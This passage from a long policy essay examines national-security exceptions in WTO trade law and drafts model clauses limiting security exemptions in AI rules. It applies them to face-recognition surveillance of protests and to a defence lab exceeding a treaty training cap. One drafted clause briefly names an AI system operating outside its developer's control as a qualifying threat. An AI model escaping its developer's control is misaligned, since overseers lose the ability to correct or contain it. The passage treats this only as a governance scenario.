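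Maruyama and Wolff estimate that an ordinary WTO dispute delays any response by three to five years. Country B would lose between $1.2 billion and $2 billion in sales in that time, compared with about $66 million in 60 days. Retaliation does not recover those sales, and it makes A's goods more expensive for B's consumers. It is meant to give A's other exporters a reason to oppose the steel tariff.

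*Security Exceptions Redux* (2024) argues that the emergency test creates an incentive to escalate. The proposal would also remove that incentive, because a wider restriction would cost more.

### Old threats and new ones

One weakness of requiring compensation for every security measure is that it treats a country under attack like one protecting its steel mills from imports. If a country stopped buying goods from its invader, the invader could claim compensation.

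In a proposal published in the *Georgetown Journal of International Law*, Hrynkiv avoids this by separating conventional from novel security measures. Conventional measures, which fit the existing list in Article XXI(b), would stay under the current rules, and a state that met those rules would owe nothing. WTO members could add subjects to the list, such as attacks on critical infrastructure.

A new clause would cover novel measures without listing the threats that qualify, so governments could use it against threats that nobody foresaw in 1947. In return, the measures could not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protectionism, and governments would have to offer compensation or accept retaliation from the first year. A new WTO committee would supervise the amounts of compensation or retaliation and periodically review the measures.

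This division suits AI reasonably well. A ban on selling drone guidance systems to an enemy army would be conventional, while a ban on a foreign chatbot because of what it might reveal in ten years would be novel. But the parties would argue about the category, because a government that could show its measure was conventional would owe no compensation. A panel would then have to interpret the list, the kind of review Maruyama and Wolff wanted to avoid.

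### Who can afford to retaliate

Retaliation works best for large economies. If B buys only $100 million of goods a year from A, it cannot cut A's exports by $400 million even by banning all of them. If A exports $2 trillion a year, a loss of $400 million is 0.02% of its exports, which its government may not notice.

The standard reply is that ordinary WTO disputes have the same weakness, since a government that loses a case and refuses to comply faces only retaliation, and only after years of litigation. Small countries could retaliate sooner when review is refused, and several could do so at once. If twenty countries had each lost $400 million, A would face $8 billion in new restrictions. But a small country would give up the chance of a public ruling that a powerful state had broken the law, which may be worth more to it than a tariff it can't afford to impose.

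Monetary compensation would help countries that import too little to retaliate with tariffs. Hrynkiv considers fixed annual payments, agreed in advance and perhaps scaled to the size of each economy. As a precedent, the United States paid the European Union in a copyright dispute and kept the infringing practice. But rich countries could buy their way out of obligations whenever they liked. A state may also refuse to pay, whereas tariffs do not require its cooperation. According to Hrynkiv, India responded to the *Devas* award by bringing corruption cases against the company to avoid compensating it.

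Critics also object that rebalancing does not stop abuse. CSIS warns that members would learn that "it is better to ask for forgiveness than permission". A government might accept retaliation against its farmers to keep a protectionist tariff that benefits its steel makers. Rebalancing also penalizes a sincere security measure as much as a protectionist one.

Maruyama and Wolff answer that governments already have an incentive to abuse the exception and currently face few consequences for doing so. This answer is convincing as long as a losing state can block a ruling by appealing. If WTO members restored a working appeal system, rebalancing would look more like a concession to governments that refuse to follow the law. Maruyama and Wolff hope that the United States would accept binding rulings on other subjects in exchange.

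### After the American defeats of 2022

The United States appealed the steel and origin marking rulings, which kept the reports from being adopted. Without an adopted report, the winning complainants could not get the WTO's permission to retaliate. In January 2023 the American ambassador, María Pagán, told WTO members that adjudicating national security had been a mistake. The United States suggested that Norway and Switzerland could bring non-violation complaints instead.

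Other governments had already retaliated against the American steel tariffs without waiting for WTO permission. China, Turkey and Russia raised tariffs on American goods. The European Union also retaliated, arguing that the American tariffs were safeguards, to which WTO rules allow a response. The United States challenged several of these countermeasures at the WTO, and the August 2023 panel report on China's duties undermined the safeguards argument.

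Brazil passed a law in 2022 that lets its government suspend trade concessions when a losing state appeals to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members. Retaliation over security measures is therefore likely to continue whatever the WTO decides. A rebalancing rule would help in practice by letting an arbitrator limit the amount of retaliation.

### What the United States offered, and then left out

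In December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the United States proposed a procedure close to Maruyama and Wolff's. According to *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024), the complainant would agree not to challenge the security claim. The state making that claim would agree not to contest the non-violation complaint, provided the complainant had not already retaliated. An arbitrator would calculate the loss, and the complainant could then suspend tariff concessions equal in value to it.

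This would have solved the main problems with non-violation complaints. The complainant would not have had to prove that the measure was a surprise, the right to retaliate would have been explicit, and nobody would have examined the measure's legality. But the guidelines mentioned only tariff concessions, so a country whose developers lost sales of AI services would have had to respond with tariffs on goods.

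The Trump administration kept the other half of the proposal. In March 2026, USTR used *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) to ask WTO members to adopt the American reading of the security exceptions as an official interpretation, under which a panel would only "note the invocation". USTR argued that litigation over security is futile because a ruling will not change a government's view of its own security.

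The section on security did not mention compensation or retaliation. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) therefore asks whether the 2024 guidelines are still on offer. Without them, other members would give up review and get nothing in return. They could also object that the proposal is not an interpretation. Hrynkiv notes that interpretations may clarify members' rights but not modify them, and every panel that has ruled on whether the listed circumstances are open to review has found that they are.

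| Proposal | Who judges the security claim | What harmed states could do |
|---|---|---|
| Maruyama and Wolff | The state that makes it | Withdraw equivalent concessions after about 60 days |
| Hrynkiv, conventional measures | The state judges necessity, and a panel checks the listed circumstances | Nothing, if the claim succeeds |
| Hrynkiv, novel measures | The state, but a panel checks for disguised protectionism | Obtain compensation, or retaliate from the first year |
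| United States, December 2024 | The state that makes it | Suspend tariff concessions up to an amount set by an arbitrator |
| United States, March 2026 | The state that makes it | The security section offers no remedy |

### The conference in Yaoundé

Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026 but did not adopt the American interpretation or agree on a plan for WTO reform. Mohamadieh (2026), in *The 14th WTO Ministerial Conference and Its Aftermath*, reports that negotiators reached a compromise draft on the last day, but that neither it nor the other drafts under discussion were adopted. The compromise draft would have settled little, since it mainly described how talks would continue and mentioned further "consultations on dispute settlement reform".

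Mohamadieh, writing for the Third World Network, a research and advocacy group based in Malaysia, largely blames American tactics for the failure. The United States wanted members to extend a ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, but offered nothing on agriculture or dispute settlement, which mattered more to many developing countries. Greer (2026), the American trade representative, drew a different lesson in *Another Fish Story From the WTO*, writing, "The World Trade Organization isn't a serious forum."

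Mohamadieh argues that a fully self-judging security exception would let the United States opt out of its obligations, including the duty not to discriminate between trading partners. Powerful states that face no plausible threat of retaliation would be the most likely to abuse it. This criticism is strongest against the 2026 proposal, which contains no right to retaliate. It also weakens the case for the 2024 version, because a right to retaliate will not deter anyone if the country holding it is too poor to use it.

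Ministers also failed to extend a moratorium on non-violation complaints under the WTO's intellectual property agreement. The moratorium's existence suggests that members are wary of the remedy.

### What other states could withdraw under an AI rule

Rebalancing could work for AI measures that mainly restrict trade. If a government bans foreign AI services on security grounds, an arbitrator can estimate the lost sales, and the developers' home countries can restrict trade of the same value.

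The harm from export controls is harder to value in money. When the United States refuses to sell chips to China, American companies lose revenue, but China loses whatever it would have built with the chips, and customs records do not measure that loss. The harm from China's controls on critical minerals is similarly hard to value, since a factory may stop for lack of a cheap material. When the two governments traded relief from these controls in 2025, neither had to show that the concessions were equivalent.

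The idea fits safety rules badly. Suppose ten countries agree to test powerful AI models for dangerous capabilities, and one of them exempts a military model on security grounds. The other nine lose no sales, and if they respond by skipping their own tests, they add to the danger. If each untested model had an independent 1% chance of causing a serious accident, going from one untested model to ten would raise the chance of at least one accident from 1% to almost 10%.

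The victims of rights violations usually live in the country that claims the exemption. If a government scans the faces of demonstrators, a neighbouring country gains nothing by scanning its own demonstrators. It could impose tariffs, but there is no accepted way to convert a wrongful arrest into an amount of trade, and the person arrested would not receive the revenue.

Paying the victims directly is more promising. The UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility leave open the possibility that a state owes compensation even when necessity excuses its conduct. A national AI law could require such compensation. If an exempt system misidentified someone who then spent two nights in a cell, the agency would pay a fixed sum from its own budget, and no court would need to decide whether the exemption was justified. The agency would then have a financial reason to test its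 software. But the victim would first have to learn that software had caused the arrest, and people who stayed away from a demonstration because of surveillance cameras would get nothing.

States could also create benefits worth withdrawing. An AI agreement might require its members to accept one another's safety certificates, and members could stop accepting those of a government that exempted too many systems. Unlike skipping tests, refusing certificates would protect the countries that did it. It would have little effect on a model that a government builds for its own army, because that model needs no foreign customers or certificate.

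## Drafting a limited security exemption for an AI rule

Compensation comes after the harm, so a drafter who wants to prevent misuse has to limit the exemption itself. The draft AI convention that the Council of Europe (2023) published before the last round of talks gave negotiators several ways to do this. One option protected any measure that a state "determines are necessary" for its national security. A stricter option let a state restrict the convention only if its AI activities "are necessary to protect essential national security interests". The stricter option omits the word "determines", so someone other than the state can check the claim of necessity.

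The governments adopted neither version. A month before they settled the final text, members of national parliaments tried to bring back the stricter one. In the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), they proposed that a state could restrict the convention's provisions only where its AI activities "are necessary to protect its national security or national defence interests". They also proposed deleting the separate, unconditional exclusion for defence.

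*Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024) gives the assembly's reasons. The European Convention on Human Rights already applies to security measures and military activities, and the Council of Europe's updated data protection convention also covers national security, with exceptions.

The assembly's wording would let a state drop a duty to publish while keeping a duty to test. But it omits "essential", which widens the range of interests a state can cite, and does not specify who decides what is necessary.

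ECNL's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, which seven other civil society groups endorsed, proposed new wording for the EU's AI Act. ECNL wanted any exemption to depend on "strict necessity and proportionality", but put those words in its explanation rather than in the clause. The clause would make the exemption "without prejudice to the application of Union law" to activities that law already covers, so a court would still have to decide which activities those are. The clause's clearest improvement is to exempt only use by member states, which would keep private suppliers under the Act.

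Korff's *Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments* (2022), written for ECNL, rejects any military exemption from the Act. Military AI would need the same testing and documentation as other high-risk systems, and independent scientists could examine the algorithms, the data and the results. To protect secrets, a drafter might allow access only to experts with security clearance.

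### What the exemption covers

These proposals concentrate on the test for an exemption and leave open how a government would claim one. A fuller text needs both. It could begin with a definition based on *La Quadrature du Net*, in which the EU's Court of Justice limited general data retention to serious threats to national security:

> "National security" means protection against specific threats that could seriously destabilise the state or directly endanger its population. It does not include ordinary crime, the general maintenance of public order or the protection of domestic industry.

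Officials can describe almost any serious danger as destabilising, so the first sentence will stop few claims. The list of exclusions gives a court more grounds for rejecting a claim, though a government can still relabel a public order problem as foreign interference.

An exclusive-purpose test, like the one in the AI Act, should apply to each use and not to the technology:

> The exemption covers a use of an AI system only to the extent that the use is solely for national security. It does not cover the sale of the system or the use of its results for another purpose.

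ECNL thinks it is impossible to establish in advance that a technology will serve only national security. It cites Pegasus, spyware that NSO Group nominally supplied for that purpose but that police allegedly used as well. Korff raises a related danger, that agencies could evade the law by passing data between police, companies and security services. The rule on results addresses this danger. The test fails if an agency runs one search for two purposes and records only the permitted one.

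The third limit is a list of circumstances, as in the GATT's security exception:

> The exemption applies only in response to (a) an armed attack or a documented threat of one; (b) a specific terrorist threat to an identified place, event or group; (c) a deliberate attempt to disable critical infrastructure; or (d) an AI system operating outside its developer's control.

The infrastructure heading follows a trade agreement between Southeast Asian countries, Australia and New Zealand, which Garg quotes as covering "deliberate attempts intended to disable or degrade" infrastructure. Garg's example of a heading to avoid is "serious internal disturbances affecting the maintenance of law and order", from the Agreement on the European Economic Area. A ministry could cite that heading whenever a large protest turned violent.

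Any closed list of circumstances will miss some new threats. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem by letting an official change certain technical limits immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. A minister could add a circumstance to the list on the same terms, with approval coming from parliament instead of the council.

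### How a government claims it

British data protection certificates and the American supply chain statutes both require a written decision by a senior official. An AI law could adapt them:

> Before the use begins, the responsible minister must sign a determination that names the system, the threat and each duty set aside, and gives the reasons. The exemption does not apply without a valid determination.

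The last sentence closes a gap left by *Djibouti v. France*, in which France breached its duty to give reasons but could still rely on its security exception. A sudden attack would justify a grace period of perhaps a day. Even under this clause, officials can write reasons to fit a decision they have already made, as a California judge found in the Pentagon's case against Anthropic.

The determination should also deal with less intrusive means:

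> The determination must explain why the government could not meet the threat while complying with each duty, and must list the alternatives the government considered. The government bears the burden of proof in any challenge.

A last-resort requirement for the exemption can be modeled on *Commission v. Austria*, which Austria lost because it could have protected its passport secrets in other ways. Garg proposes that trade panels read such a requirement into the duty of good faith, but the drafter of a new rule can state it explicitly. The requirement can still fail if a deferential court accepts a weak explanation, or if a confident court prefers an alternative that turns out not to work.

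A third clause brings in someone who can see the secret file:

> The minister must send the determination within 24 hours to an independent body whose members hold security clearance. The body may inspect the system and its records, act on complaints and suspend the exemption.

The Parliamentary Assembly wanted the convention's national oversight bodies to have investigative powers and the power to act on complaints. The power to suspend goes further, but without it the body could only object. The body may fail because it depends on the agency for information, or because its members come to see threats as the agency does. Direct access to the system's logs would help with the first problem, and fixed terms and a rule against recruiting mainly from the agencies would help with the second.

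### What happens afterwards

Time limits have a model in the Court of Justice's data retention rulings, which allow general retention only for a limited, renewable period:

> The exemption ends after 90 days, or sooner if the threat ends. The independent body may renew it on new evidence. If the body makes no decision, the exemption ends.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines AI treaties that last for a fixed term and end with a vote on renewal. An expiry date is easy to verify, but Finke warns that developers could prepare for it and that interest groups could organise around the vote. The treaty's restrictions lapse if governments fail to agree on renewal. A fixed term on a security exemption has the opposite effect, because the ordinary rule returns when the exemption lapses, so delay favours regulation. The risk is that renewal could become routine,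 as with France's repeated one-year orders for data retention.

An exempt agency also needs substitute rules:

> The agency must assess the system's risks before and during its use, test its accuracy, keep a record of each use, and have a person check any result before acting against anyone.

The first duty is to assess an AI system's impact before deployment and throughout its use, as Francesca Fanucci of ECNL and Catherine Connolly of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots call for. The closest legal model is the White House's 2024 framework for national security AI, now apparently withdrawn. An agency that judges its own test results may approve a poor system, so the independent auditors Korff proposes would be useful here.

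The last clause is a remedy:

> Anyone harmed by an exempt use may claim compensation from the agency, whether or not the exemption was valid. If it was not valid, the agency must also delete the data and may not use the results.

The first sentence is modelled on the law of state responsibility. Korff adds a condition from a 2022 Court of Justice ruling on airline passenger data. On his reading, an AI system whose decisions nobody can explain violates the essence of the right to a remedy, because a person cannot contest a match without knowing what produced it. Most victims of secret surveillance will never file a claim, so the independent body should inform them once secrecy is no longer needed.

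### A summit and the protests after it

Suppose a law requires a judge's approval, an accuracy test and an entry in a public register before an authority uses live face recognition, but exempts national security. An interior ministry learns that five people plan to attack a summit in six weeks. The ministry buys a system, cites the exemption and skips all three steps. Police arrest two of the five at the summit, and the other three escape.

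The ministry leaves the cameras on and, over the next two months, scans the crowds at protests against rent increases for the three fugitives and for 40 people who organised the protests. ECNL's *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* describes this kind of shift, in which tools for detecting terrorism end up being used to monitor street activism.

Under a **fully self-judging clause**, the ministry wins on every point. A court can confirm only that the ministry has invoked the exemption, so it makes no difference that the organisers' names are on the watchlist.

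**Good-faith review.** The use of face recognition at the summit passes easily, because it is a plausible way to find known attackers. The search for the fugitives passes too, since they may still be dangerous and could be anywhere in the city. If the court examines each search separately, as the panel did in Qatar's case against Saudi Arabia, the search for the organisers fails because nothing connects them with the planned attack. That search would pass if the ministry produced a report, even a doubtful one, that the fugitives had friends among the organisers.

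**Listed circumstances.** Under the list above, the summit qualifies as an identified event under a specific terrorist threat. The protests do not, because the ministry has no evidence that anyone plans to attack them, so even the search for the fugitives is not exempt. The outcome also depends on which list the rule uses. The summit would probably not qualify under the GATT's emergency heading either, since a plot by a domestic group need not disturb relations between states. A violent protest might qualify under the European Economic Area's wording.

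In the necessity review, the court asks why the ministry could not comply with each duty. Six weeks was long enough to test the system and to apply to a judge, who could have decided in private. But a public register entry might have warned the group, so the summit is exempt only from registration. The same reasoning applies to the fugitives. The search for the organisers has no security justification.

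| Standard | Summit | Fugitives at the protests | Organisers at the protests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully self-judging | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Good faith | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Listed circumstances | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Necessity | Exempt from registration only | Exempt from registration only | Not exempt |

Necessity review is stricter than the list in the summit case and more lenient in the fugitive case. A drafter who combines the two gets the stricter result in both cases, and may regret it if the fugitives attack again. Without the exemption, though, the ministry can keep the cameras on if it follows the ordinary law, under which a judge could approve a search for three named suspects and would presumably refuse one for 40 organisers.

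The expiry clause would settle much of this without a dispute over motives. An exemption tied to the summit would end when the threat to the summit ended, so the ministry would have to sign a new determination before the first protest. It would have to name the organisers as a threat in writing, and if it left them out, its use of the system would be unlawful.

### A defence laboratory under a training limit

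Few published proposals for AI treaties deal with security exemptions, though some limit military freedom in other ways. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, would ban both governments and companies from any training run above 10²⁴ calculations. A technical body can allow larger runs for activities that its director considers safe, such as safety tests or medical technology, but each member of the governing council, at first the United States and China, can veto the permission. The examples do not include military purposes, and a military purpose would not by itself show that a run was safe.

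Suppose a treaty copies the limit but adds a security exemption, and one party uses it for a defence laboratory. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need 7.3 days to do 10²² calculations. A laboratory with 1,600 chips would therefore reach the limit of 10²⁴ in about a week. Those chips would cost roughly $50 million at the paper's 2025 prices, which is very little for a defence ministry.

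Good-faith review is almost useless in this case, because the government sincerely wants a stronger military model and such a model plausibly protects the country. Limiting the exemption to a list of wartime circumstances would stop the laboratory in peacetime but not during a war, when the pressure to cut corners on safety is greatest. Under necessity review, the government might argue that a rival was secretly breaking the limit. A tribunal could reasonably ask whether the government had first requested an inspection of the rival, but the ruling would come months after the training run had finished. Even if the government then deleted the model, nobody else could be sure that no copy remained.

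A limit of this kind therefore has to require permission in advance. Scher and colleagues already do this for medium-sized runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations, which cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve in writing. Their draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so the government would have to explain its actions. The drawback is that a rival gains a veto over military research.

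Finke considers open withdrawal instead. As under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a state could withdraw after disclosing the extraordinary events behind its decision. It would have to give four months' notice, a period Finke bases on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far. The other parties would have time to respond, whereas a secret exemption gives them no warning. But states can disagree about whether a withdrawal is valid, as they have over North Korea's departure from the NPT.

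### Would governments accept these limits?

Governments have often refused to let an AI rule bind their security services. They rejected the necessity wording for the Council of Europe convention and added national security to the AI Act's exclusions. Any proposal that needs the consent of every large state will probably lose its most important clauses.

Arms control shows that states can agree to inspections of their military sites. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in two treaties, one on intermediate-range missiles and one on strategic arms, and Scher and colleagues count hundreds of inspections in the first few years of the second. Finke attributes similar concessions under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. The NPT is a weaker precedent for the leading AI powers, because it requires inspections only of states without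 nuclear weapons. The two American-Soviet treaties are a closer precedent for a limit on AI training, because each side gained by restraining the other.

No such bargain exists for face recognition, because a government gains little when its neighbour stops scanning protesters. National parliaments and courts are more likely to set limits there. A treaty could also let a reluctant state opt out alone. During the convention talks, campaigners told the American government to seek an exception for itself and not to ask every other country to "sacrifice safeguards", according to Ævarsdóttir's report. The final convention forbids almost all reservations, so a state that wanted an exception only for itself had reason to press for one that covered every country.

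The design of a review affects how many secrets it can expose. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving certain factories without entering the factories or the vehicles. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends similar restraint for data centres, with a few structured inspections that count and check specific hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests inspecting only the largest clusters, and perhaps only randomly chosen chips, to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring. At sensitive sites, Scher and colleagues would rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access.

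Governments can also reduce the problem before inspections begin by keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes. This would not help with a model trained on classified data, because the secret is in the computer itself. For domestic surveillance, a law can provide for closed hearings like the British ones.

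The objection that courts will defer to the government has the most support in recent cases. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a statute that required necessity, and France's highest administrative court accepted that terrorism justified general data retention. Stricter wording will not change the mind of a judge who believes that security decisions belong to the executive.

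Several of the clauses require that judge to decide only questions of fact: whether a minister signed before the cameras went on, whether the independent body received the determination, and whether 90 days have passed. If the exemption lapses automatically when a step is missed or the 90 days run out, a court can enforce the limit without second-guessing an intelligence assessment. Reasons written in advance also make later contradictions easier to find. The clause on less intrusive means cannot be settled by such simple facts, so its effect will depend on who hears the case.
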